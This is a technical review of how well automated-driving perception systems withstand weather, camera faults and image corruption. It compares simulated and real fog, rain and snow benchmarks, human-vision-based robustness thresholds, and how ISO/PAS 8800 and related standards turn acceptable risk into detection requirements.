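
The 2009 method gave the best detection of the three, even though its output scored worse on PSNR and SSIM than the original foggy image. Panwar and colleagues explain that it boosts contrast aggressively, and that detectors rely more on outlines and contrast than on faithful colour and texture. The neural dehazer restored the image far better but helped the detector slightly less. PSNR and SSIM can therefore show that a severity scale is uneven, but they don't measure how hard each level is for a detector. Becker and colleagues treat all three measures only as descriptions of the damage to the image.

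### Camera and system faults

A vehicle's camera can also break. Becker and colleagues simulate such faults with 16 programs from a 2024 benchmark. The programs cover damage to the camera (a failed focus motor, an obstructed lens), errors in image processing (wrong white balance, failed correction of dead pixels) and faults on the circuit board or in the cabling. One of the 16 simulates fog, which is weather rather than a camera fault.

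Many of these faults do not fit a five-step scale. The "broken sensor" program gives about 19.1 dB at every level, because a sensor is either broken or not. The program for faulty gamma correction, which sets how bright the midtones look, gives 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 at level 2 and 16.6 at level 3. Level 2 is nearly harmless, probably because the setting passes close to its correct value as it moves from too low to too high. The mildest memory fault (17.8 dB) also changes the image far more than the worst white balance fault (27.3 dB).

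When Becker and colleagues ran the detector on these images, they found abrupt failures that the usual corruption programs do not represent well. Averaging over five severity levels makes little sense for a fault that is either present or absent. A developer would do better to ask how often the fault occurs and how quickly the vehicle can detect it. Becker and colleagues' taxonomy also has a group for faults that unfold over time, such as flicker, dropped frames and a lens that keeps refocusing. These faults have no detection scores yet because the tests used single images.

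### Do simulated corruptions predict failures in recorded weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They studied segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at level 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

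| Simulated corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow predicts results in real snow well, even though it looks quite unlike real snow. Simulated fog predicts results in real fog poorly, and frost predicts them better, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably show which real condition it represents. The brightness result is less surprising, because the brightness corruption lightens images while night darkens them.

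Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons between models, which seems too generous. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, is 58% for the mean of all 15 corruptions and 12% for fog. A model that is better in clear weather will also tend to do better on both tests, which raises the correlation even if the simulated weather is unrealistic. Comparing how far each model falls from its clean score would remove much of this effect. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis and takes even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for simulating weather instead of recording it, though they provide little.

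Michaelis and colleagues reported in 2019 that detectors with better scores on their synthetic benchmark were also more robust to natural rain, snow and fog. This finding only concerns which models do better, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a 20% loss in simulated fog means a 20% loss on the road.

### What recorded weather adds to the problem

Testing on real images avoids the need for a simulator, but the rest of the scene can't be controlled. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the American dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest loss was at night, at 62.90% of clear-weather mAP. DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept the smallest share of its clear-weather mAP on average, at 69%.

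The clear baseline comes from BDD100K, so part of each loss reflects ACDC's different roads and camera rather than the weather. Some classes also have few examples. Mahin and colleagues found that buses were the most sensitive class, but the fog images contain only 23 buses, and the night images contain only 22 trucks.

*COCO-O* (2023) tested more than 100 detectors on images collected online and likewise found transformer detectors more vulnerable than older designs. Only one of its six image groups covers weather, and the others include sketches, cartoons and tattoos. Its images differ more from ordinary COCO photographs than artificially corrupted ones do, but mostly in ways that a car's camera will not encounter.

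Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two datasets recorded in winter and sorted the frames by the number of laser points that came from falling snow. Average precision rose as the snowfall got heavier, whereas simulations typically show a steady decline.

Yang and Bos checked whether the snowflakes could be raising the scores. On one dataset, filtering out the snow points improved average precision by 6.72% on average, so falling snow does harm detection. But the scores still rose with snowfall after filtering. They depended most on how many laser points landed on a car and how far away it was, and cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more points. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters laser light back more evenly than shiny paint does, though they have not yet tested this. Simulators that add only falling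 flakes leave this effect out.

Without that analysis, someone could read the same data as proof that lidar detectors are robust to heavy snow. It is also possible to overstate the effect of snow. Yang and Bos cite an earlier study that found vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but that study merged datasets from different lidars, so differences between the sensors may have caused some of the drop.

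Fog gives the clearest evidence that simulated and real conditions differ for a detector. Panwar and colleagues raised mAP from 0.272 to 0.647 in their densest simulated fog by training the detector on images with the same fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tested this approach on real fog. They trained detectors on about 270,000 Waymo Open Dataset images, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on 1,140 foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, a road dataset also known as DENSE.

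| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.059 |

Training on simulated fog brought no benefit. A detector trained on a few hundred real foggy images from the same dataset reached 0.255 on held-out images, so something besides fog must have lowered the scores, most likely the change of camera and country. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure comes from the fog simulation. Training on fog from a second simulator, Multifog KITTI, didn't help either, as the detector scored 0.060 with both clear and foggy training images.

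Training on more realistic-looking fog did not help detectors much either. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of simulated images, and the participants judged the new fog more realistic than Multifog KITTI's in 93% of comparisons. After further training on real fog, detectors first trained on the new fog and those first trained on Multifog KITTI had statistically indistinguishable scores.

### What physical units would add

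Fog has a natural unit, the distance at which it cuts contrast to 5% of its clear-air value, which meteorologists call visibility. If the fog is even, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance $d$, at a rate $\beta$ that depends on the fog's density:

$$t(d) = e^{-\beta d} \qquad\qquad V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

The official definition of fog is visibility below 1,000 metres. Panwar and colleagues set their three levels to about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and their camera detector, trained on clear-weather images, lost 19%, 34% and 61% of its mAP. A developer can compare these figures with an operational design domain that permits driving down to 100 metres of visibility, which would be impossible if the severity were given only as "level 3".

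Measuring fog by visibility in metres also makes datasets comparable. Foggy Cityscapes, an older set of street scenes with simulated fog, has three levels, with visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Its densest fog is only slightly thicker than the lightest fog in FogDrive, which also has three levels. The two datasets would look alike if their levels were only ranked from lightest to densest.

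Visibility also works as a measure of fog for lidar, but fog weakens the laser pulse more than the light reaching a camera because the pulse crosses the fog twice. At 50 metres of visibility, 5% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches a camera, while a laser pulse returns from the car with 0.25% of its clear-air strength. In Panwar and colleagues' densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

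The unit for rain is millimetres per hour. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) points out that a common driving simulator sets rain only by a density from 0 to 1, with no link to rainfall. Its method converts a range such as 43 to 48 mm/h to a visibility of roughly 300 to 200 metres, because rain dims the view as well as adding streaks. It also estimates how many drops hit the part of the windscreen in front of the camera. Rain of 45 mm/h puts 45 litres of water on each square metre in an hour, or about 3,000 drops a second if every drop is 2 millimetres across. A camera that looks through a 10-by-10-centimetre patch and takes 30 images a second therefore gets about one new drop per image. The estimate leaves out the car's own speed, though a moving windscreen runs into more drops. The same method sets the severity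 of sensor damage as the percentage of defective pixels, which an engineer can check on a real camera.

Physical units do not capture everything that affects a sensor. Two fogs with equal visibility can contain droplets of different sizes, which scatter laser light differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that a lidar simulation based on visibility alone overestimates detection compared with one that uses droplet sizes. The two simulations gave similar results in moderate fog but differed more in dense fog. A snowfall gauge would not have explained Yang and Bos's result either, because it does not measure the snow lying on parked cars.

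The larger obstacle is that most recorded datasets lack these measurements. Panwar and colleagues list the fog in both ACDC and DENSE as uncalibrated, so no one can match a simulated level to it exactly. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, instead requires its simulated rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs on a few image statistics. This makes extreme settings less likely, but it does not test whether models rank the same in real weather.

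*Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 lidar frames recorded in real fog that was produced artificially, graded by how much the fog weakened the signal, plus 12,000 simulated frames. Its sensor records the full curve of returning light. These recordings showed that the standard method, which keeps only the peaks, discards most returns from objects in dense fog. A later version of the paper is due to report detection results.

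## Can human vision set the range a system must handle?

Human vision can set a minimum range for corruptions of camera images. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect a machine's either. The amount of blur or frost a system must handle then comes from an experiment with people instead of a programmer's list of five settings. So far, researchers have measured these ranges for general photographs without fog, rain or snow, so a developer can't use the published thresholds for a road vehicle without adapting them.

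The idea first appeared in a short position paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020). It separates changes people cannot see from changes they can see but cope with. If two images look identical to a person, there is no good reason for a detector's output to differ between them. For visible changes, someone has to show that people cope.

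The paper's example is a single street photograph with slight Gaussian noise (variance 0.001). The noise made YOLOv4, a camera detector, mistake a sign for a traffic light, but also find a car it had missed before. Software used to estimate when noise becomes visible put the limit for this photograph at a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is a standard deviation of 66 grey levels out of 255, about as strong as level 4 noise in ImageNet-C. Anyone would notice noise that strong, so the estimate is hard to believe. The 2022 study tested people directly.

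### Measuring how much an image has changed

The settings of a corruption program do not reliably show how a corruption affects what people see. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to recognise, but brightening an already bright one by the same amount makes them harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the change in the image itself, using visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the corrupted image and divides it by the amount they could extract from the original. The calculation assumes that corruption weakens the image's patterns and adds noise, and it includes further noise to represent the limits of human eyesight.

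A VIF of 1 means that no information has been lost, and a value above 1 means that the change improved the image. The visual change between an original image $x$ and its corrupted version $x'$ is:

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or } \text{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A separate formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is used to judge whether a change is invisible. The same software check produced the doubtful limit in 2020, but it matters less here because experiments with people determine where the range ends.

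VIF suits blur, noise and changes in brightness, contrast or colour, but not corruptions that move or bend objects, such as elastic transform.

### Choosing the corruptions

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways a computer vision system can go wrong, to select corruptions that could cause an accident. Each entry names a place in the process (such as the light source, the air, the object or the camera), a property of it, and how that property changes. Entry 1018, for example, concerns the camera's focus and corresponds to defocus blur. Hu and colleagues removed entries about algorithms, multiple cameras and changes over time, which a single altered image cannot represent, and kept 954.

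Two software collections offered 50 corruptions. Of these, 45 matched an entry on the checklist, and 31 of those could vary continuously. Several corruptions can match the same entry, so the researchers kept one per entry, which left eight. Frost is the only weather condition among them.

### The experiment with people

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose "car" or "not car". For each corruption, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted photographs and collected five answers for each image. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. The main experiment produced 80,000 answers. Half were for originals, because people also make mistakes on uncorrupted photographs shown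 so briefly.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. In each interval they compared people's accuracy with their accuracy on the originals, using a one-sided binomial test. This test calculates how likely such a low accuracy would be by chance if people were really doing as well as before. The human-tolerated range ends where the drop becomes statistically significant. (The formal rule in the paper is worded differently and ends the range where the probability of a drop reaches 5%, which would be far more cautious.)

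They set a second threshold the same way for agreement, the share of answers that stay the same when the image is corrupted. The table gives both thresholds for ImageNet photographs and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images on which they tested four corruptions.

| Corruption | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, agreement | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
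| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People could still tell cars from other things when blur had removed nearly all the visual information, as measured by VIF. With colour jitter, which changes colours at random, they began to fail when half as much had been removed. The same $\Delta_v$ can therefore be harder for people under one corruption than under another, so each corruption needs its own threshold.

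The contrast thresholds look unreliable. On ImageNet, people's answers began to change at 0.28, well before their accuracy fell at 0.77, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell first. To check stability, Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference from the full results. This is weak evidence because each subset is part of the full set it was compared with.

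The end of the range also depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose an interval contains 125 answers and people are right on 95% of the originals. The test would detect a drop only if their accuracy fell to about 91%. With 500 answers, it would detect a fall to about 93%. A larger experiment would therefore tend to give a shorter human-tolerated range, even if people's eyesight were the same.

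### Two pass marks

Hu and colleagues turn the thresholds into two robustness criteria. Correctness-preservation requires a model's performance $m$ on images corrupted within the accuracy threshold $t_c$ to be at least as good as on the originals:

$$m(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge m_{\text{clean}}$$

For a classifier, $m$ is accuracy, and for a detector it could be average precision. Prediction-preservation looks only at whether the model's answer stays the same. The share of unchanged predictions $s$ within the agreement threshold $t_p$ must be at least as high as under a barely noticeable change $\epsilon$:

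$$s(\Delta_v \le t_p) \ge s(\Delta_v \le \epsilon)$$

A developer could apply this second criterion to unlabelled road footage. But it counts every changed answer as a fault, even when the change corrects a mistake, as with the car that YOLOv4 found only after the noise was added.

A bad model can meet either criterion, which is the same weakness the "maintains its level" definition has. In the paper's illustration of correctness-preservation, ResNet-50 meets the requirement even though it classifies only one of three clean car photographs and two of six brightened ones correctly. A usable criterion would also need a minimum accuracy on clean images.

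The researchers tested people separately in each interval of the corruption range, but the criteria also average over the whole range, which can hide a sharp drop in performance under the heaviest corruption.

### Why no model passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Their example is ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 0.9953 on clean images and 0.9908 on noisy ones, a loss of 0.0045, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a model must have a loss that is still zero or less after the addition of 1.645 standard deviations:

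$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145 > 0$$

ResNet-50 therefore fails correctness-preservation. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045, or about 0.0085.

This rule is much stricter than "at least as good". If a model is equally accurate on noisy and clean images, its measured loss of accuracy will vary around zero from test to test. It passes only if chance makes it look better on the noisy images by at least 1.645 standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time. More test images would not help, because the required margin shrinks with the standard deviation. Only a model that is actually more accurate on noisy images can pass reliably.

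ResNet-50 could not have met the rule. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, its accuracy on noisy images would have had to be at least 0.9953 + 0.0100, or 100.5%. A better model would probably have a smaller standard deviation, but the test still leaves little room when clean accuracy is already above 99%.

The failure of all 13 models is therefore weak evidence that they are less robust than people. The sizes of the losses are more informative. In the published results, the CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy within the human-tolerated range, which shows a real weakness. The ImageNet models lost at most about 0.5 points, which may be too small to matter.

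The test also holds models to a stricter standard of proof, since the human-tolerated range ends only when the data prove that people have got worse, while a model fails unless the data prove that it has not. A fairer test would allow a small loss, fixed in advance. With a limit of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet-50 would pass under noise, because its loss plus the safety margin comes to 1.45 points. Someone would still have to justify the 1.5-point limit on safety grounds.

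Hu and colleagues argue that prediction-preservation finds problems that accuracy misses. Their clearest example is a CIFAR-10 model called RLATAugMixNoJSD, which ranks second of seven for correctness under JPEG compression but last for prediction-preservation. This gap may be a clerical error. In the same results, another model, RLAT, keeps 97.7% of its predictions while its accuracy falls from 99.3% to 94.4%. Every correct answer that becomes wrong is a changed prediction, so accuracy cannot fall by almost five points while 97.7% of predictions stay unchanged over the same range. The figures for the two models were probably swapped.

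### From a cut-off to a curve

A threshold divides images into those a model must handle and those it may fail on, and says nothing about how quickly performance falls. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure the whole decline. They plot accuracy against visual change, from an untouched image ($\Delta_v = 0$) to one that has lost all its visual information ($\Delta_v = 1$), and take the area under the smoothed curve $s_a$:

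$$\hat{R}_a = \int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$$

Visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally. A second version uses prediction consistency instead of accuracy.

ImageNet-C's five settings per corruption leave out many degrees of visual change. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. ImageNet-C covered from 33% of the scale for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness, while their own test sets covered 59% to 100%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, and this affects how models rank. Two versions of NoisyMix have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise images, but one is clearly better over the full range.

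For the human side, 7,718 people each saw images for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals, covering 14 corruptions. Two scores then compare a model's curve with the human one:

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\text{area by which people lead}}{\text{area under the human curve}} \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{\text{area by which the model leads}}{\text{area under the model's curve}}$$

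The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) equals 1 if the model matches or beats people at every degree of change. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model beats people at any degree. Two scores are needed so that a model's lead in heavy noise does not cancel out a deficit in light noise. Under glass blur, for example, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a VCR of 0.468, an HMRI of 0.569 and an MRSI of 0.003. From these figures, people's VCR was about 0.82.

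None of the 21 models matched human accuracy across the full range of Gaussian noise, though the best three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gaps under blur, and vision transformers came closest to human performance overall. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

The same three models matched or beat people in prediction consistency at every level of Gaussian noise, but this comparison favours the models. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human score is based on answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clean image. Each model's score is based only on its own answers, and a model always gives the same answer to the same image.

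Retraining ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images from the new test range raised its VCR under glass blur from 0.468 to 0.647 and its HMRI from 0.569 to 0.770. However, the model was retrained on the same type of corruption used to test it. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which supplied the design for these experiments, found that networks trained on one type of distortion consistently beat people on that type but did extremely badly on others.

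People responded almost identically to four kinds of noise, and almost identically to five kinds of blur. Because a full experiment on one corruption takes about five and a half hours of participants' time, researchers can save time by testing people on one kind of noise and one kind of blur, then applying the results to the others in each group. The models have to be tested on each kind separately. At visual changes above 0.8, for example, they performed better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, although people hardly notice the difference between the two.

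### Extending the range to detection

A car-or-not-car experiment does not show how well people locate objects, so it is not enough for testing a detector. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split the job in two. Localisation means finding the object, and classification means naming an object whose box is already given. Precision then becomes a product:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{precision}_{\text{localisation}} \times \text{precision}_{\text{classification, given the box}}$$

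People do each part separately under a time limit, and each part has its own range of change that people tolerate. According to *Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement, the researchers test precision and recall separately at the point on the precision-recall curve where they have the most human data, and keep the shorter of the two ranges. They then apply that range to the whole curve, although people might tolerate less change at other points.

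A detector that meets the separate requirements for localisation and classification must also meet the requirement for detection as a whole, because overall precision is the product of the two precisions and neither has fallen. But a detector can meet the overall requirement while failing one of the separate ones. If localisation precision falls from 0.80 to 0.75 while classification precision rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the product rises from 0.56 to 0.60 even though localisation is worse.

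Scoring localisation and classification separately can reveal differences between detectors with the same average precision. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people in PASCAL VOC, a general photo collection. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second seems the better choice for a vehicle that must brake for anything in its path, because locating an obstacle matters more for that task than classifying it.

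The human data for detection are thin. *Human Experiment*, another page of the supplement, lists only two corruptions, frost and brightness.

### Would the thresholds hold on the road?

A driver looks at the road for much longer than 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels only 2.7 metres. The short glance is meant to make the comparison fair by limiting people to roughly one pass through the visual system, as in the networks under test. With more time and a moving scene, people would probably recognise objects through heavier corruption, so the short glance makes the range too narrow. But the participants also knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, whereas a driver who isn't expecting a pedestrian may miss one even in clear air.

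The two-way choice probably makes the range too long. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a car is easier than saying whether it is a car, a van or a bus, and a guess between two options is right half the time. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an existing experiment with 16 categories in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. People's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images in all but 7 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The original experiment deliberately included very strong distortions, and Xu and colleagues used a different statistical test, so the result can't be converted directly into a shorter range. But it suggests that people tolerate much less distortion when the question is harder.

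Xu and colleagues also avoid the need for an image-quality formula. They score each distortion by how far it lowers people's accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{\text{standard deviation of } l_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

Here $l$ is a person's accuracy after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The more negative the score, the harder the images are for people. Level 3 blur and level 3 noise are not equally hard, and the score accounts for this difference, at least for human viewers. However, every new distortion needs new human data, while software can compute $\Delta_v$ for any image.

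Their results also make average accuracy weaker evidence that a system meets the standard in the title of Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper, which is that it should see whatever a human can. Models usually beat people on undistorted or lightly distorted images, but they make different mistakes. One person's mistakes predict another person's better than they predict any model's. A model can therefore match human accuracy within the range of distortion that people tolerate and still fail on a particular car that nearly everyone would recognise. Testing the model only on corrupted images that people classified correctly would come closer to that standard.

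The choice of photographs is a bigger problem for driving. ImageNet's car pictures often show one large car, while a road scene may contain a pedestrian 20 pixels tall. Blur that leaves the large car recognisable could erase the pedestrian, and $\Delta_v$ would not reflect this because it describes the whole image. Hu and colleagues accept that thresholds apply only to the kind of images they were measured on, and the difference between 0.94 and 0.60 for JPEG compression on their two datasets shows how much this can matter. They suggest that results from road scenes could be reused for the same area and type of camera. A manufacturer could easily collect these results, since each corruption takes a few hours of participants' time, and could include fog and rain and set separate thresholds for near and distant objects.

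### Sensors that see what people cannot

The method has no obvious equivalent for lidar or radar. VIF models how the eye takes in a picture, and no one has everyday experience of recognising pedestrians in a cloud of laser points. Lidar studies therefore compare detectors with one another. On corrupted ONCE data, Han and colleagues report an average precision of only 4.19 out of 100 for the original PointRCNN on pedestrians, but there is no human result to show whether a person could have recognised the pedestrians it missed.

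Even when the sensor is a camera, the participants saw only what it had recorded. If low sun washes out half the image and hides a pedestrian, people looking at the picture will miss the pedestrian too, so that condition falls outside the human-tolerated range. A driver on the same road might have seen the pedestrian, because the eye copes with a wider range of brightness than many cameras do. The experiment tests how well a model interprets an image, and a poor camera makes the test easier to pass because it narrows the range of conditions the model must handle.

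The limits of human sight are also a poor reason to excuse a machine. In fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian from a driver, the rule requires nothing of the perception system, though radar or a thermal camera might still detect the person. The human-tolerated range is therefore only a minimum, and the operational design domain has to specify the conditions beyond it. People also slow down when they cannot see well. A test of eyesight does not capture this, but a benchmark such as the "competent human driver" in an example from BSI, the British standards body, can account for it.

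## What input range and pass mark do vehicle safety standards lead to?

Vehicle safety standards give manufacturers a method for setting their own input ranges and pass marks for perception systems, but don't set common ones. The manufacturer describes where the vehicle will drive, decides how much risk is acceptable there, and derives the conditions the model must handle and the score it must reach. In a worked example that BSI published in January 2025, this method leads to a required mAP of 0.90 for stop signs under variations in six conditions, such as rain and glare.

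### Three standards and the gap between them

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in fog. The standard's introduction lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as one possible cause. A different standard covers deliberate attacks.

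Under ISO 21448, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target, a value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. ISO gives "one accident per X km" as an example, with X to be derived from traffic statistics. The criterion may also be qualitative, although *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the standard's examples heavily favour quantitative ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that the standard refers to "performance targets" for parts of the vehicle, such as a detector, but never defines the term. None of the earlier work that paper reviews examines whether a target met in one condition is also met in another, which is the main question for robustness.

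ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), known as ISO 34503, explains how to describe an operational design domain. It requires an objective measurement for every attribute but lets the manufacturer set the boundary. One manufacturer might allow only rain below 2.5 mm/h, and another might allow heavy rain for up to two minutes. A manufacturer who lists a broad attribute such as "rainfall" also accepts all its predefined subdivisions, so a vague description widens the domain. Tests should cover driving inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the correct response may be to refuse to start.

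The newest of the three is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 21448, and the older ISO 26262 on electronic faults, to the AI parts of a vehicle. It sets no general pass mark because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure acceptably low risk. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, a structured case linking the safety claim to the evidence. ISO already lists the document for revision.

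*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says the older standards do not provide this conversion for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends a separate threshold for each hazard, with a remaining risk no greater than a competent human driver's, but someone still has to convert a number of accidents into a detection score.

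### The semantic and the syntactic input space

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the BSI example, goes through that conversion for a camera system that detects traffic signs. It divides the input range into two parts. The semantic input space is the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, including its roads, weather and light, described in the format of ISO 34503. For example, a stop sign in heavy rain at dusk is a semantic condition. The syntactic input space is the form of the sensor data, including the data format and the image size and resolution. Corruption benchmarks mix semantic conditions such as fog with syntactic ones such as JPEG compression.

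In Hawkins's system, software prepares each image before the model receives it, and may reject images that are too dark or too noisy. Rejection can trigger a safe response by the vehicle. It also narrows the range of images that the model has to handle, so the share of rejected images should appear beside the score, because a system could otherwise pass any fog test by rejecting every foggy image.

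### From missed signs to three requirements

The safety analysis begins with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it should meet on such a distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the engineers then decide how many frames must contain a correct detection. The vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

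| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1, missed signs | Correct detection, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres |
| SR2, false signs | Where there is no stop sign, no detection of one "with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| SR3, position | Detection within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position |

Hawkins does not publish the permitted number of misses, the number of signs or the speed, so readers can't check how the 95% and the 80 metres follow from them.

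SR1 also fails to limit the quantity the analysis started from, because it counts frames instead of signs. At 30 miles per hour, a camera that takes 30 images a second records about 180 frames over the last 80 metres. A detector that misses a random 5% of the frames on every approach would meet SR1 and do little harm. But a detector that finds 95 out of 100 signs in every frame and never finds the other five would also meet SR1, and a car relying on it would drive past those five stop signs.

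SR2 is ambiguous, and an independent tester would need to know which of two meanings Hawkins intended. It may mean that the detector must report nothing in at least 99% of frames without a stop sign, which would still permit 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames a second. Or it may forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99%, which would allow any number of false signs at 98%.

### Can mAP stand in for the three requirements?

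Hawkins next replaces all three with a single score, an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. With only one class, mAP is the same as average precision (AP). The score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Hawkins notes that developers must justify that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements. The example does not include that justification, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could provide it.

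An AP of 0.90 is too low a pass mark for missed signs. AP cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, because precision is never above 1, so an AP of 0.90 guarantees a recall of only 90%. A detector that finds nine signs in ten and never gives a false alarm scores exactly 0.90, yet its recall is below the 95% in SR1.

Precision, the score that reflects false detections, depends on the share of test images that contain a stop sign. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the images without any. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision is 99%. If only one in 200 does, which is closer to ordinary driving, its precision falls to 32% with the same error rates, because many more images have no stop sign and can produce a false detection.

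Position is the worst match, because IoU compares boxes in the flat image and SR3 concerns metres on the road. A sideways error of 1.2 metres is easy to catch, since it would move the box completely off most signs, but an error in distance may barely change the IoU. If a vehicle uses box size to estimate the distance to a sign 80 metres away, a well-centred box whose sides are 1.5% too long puts the sign 1.2 metres too close but still has an IoU of 0.97. At an IoU of 0.5, a common threshold, the estimated distance could be anywhere from 57 to 113 metres. A map or a second sensor could correct the estimate, but then mAP would not be the evidence that the system meets SR3.

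Hawkins suggests calculating distances from the video to show that any box that fails the IoU limit also fails the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres off also fails the IoU limit. The example includes none of these calculations, and its mAP requirement does not specify an IoU threshold.

Testing the three requirements directly would be simpler and more convincing. mAP would still be useful for comparing candidate models during development. Hawkins's process involves training many candidates, discarding those that fall below the required mAP, and selecting one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs.

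### Six features and 1,728 combinations

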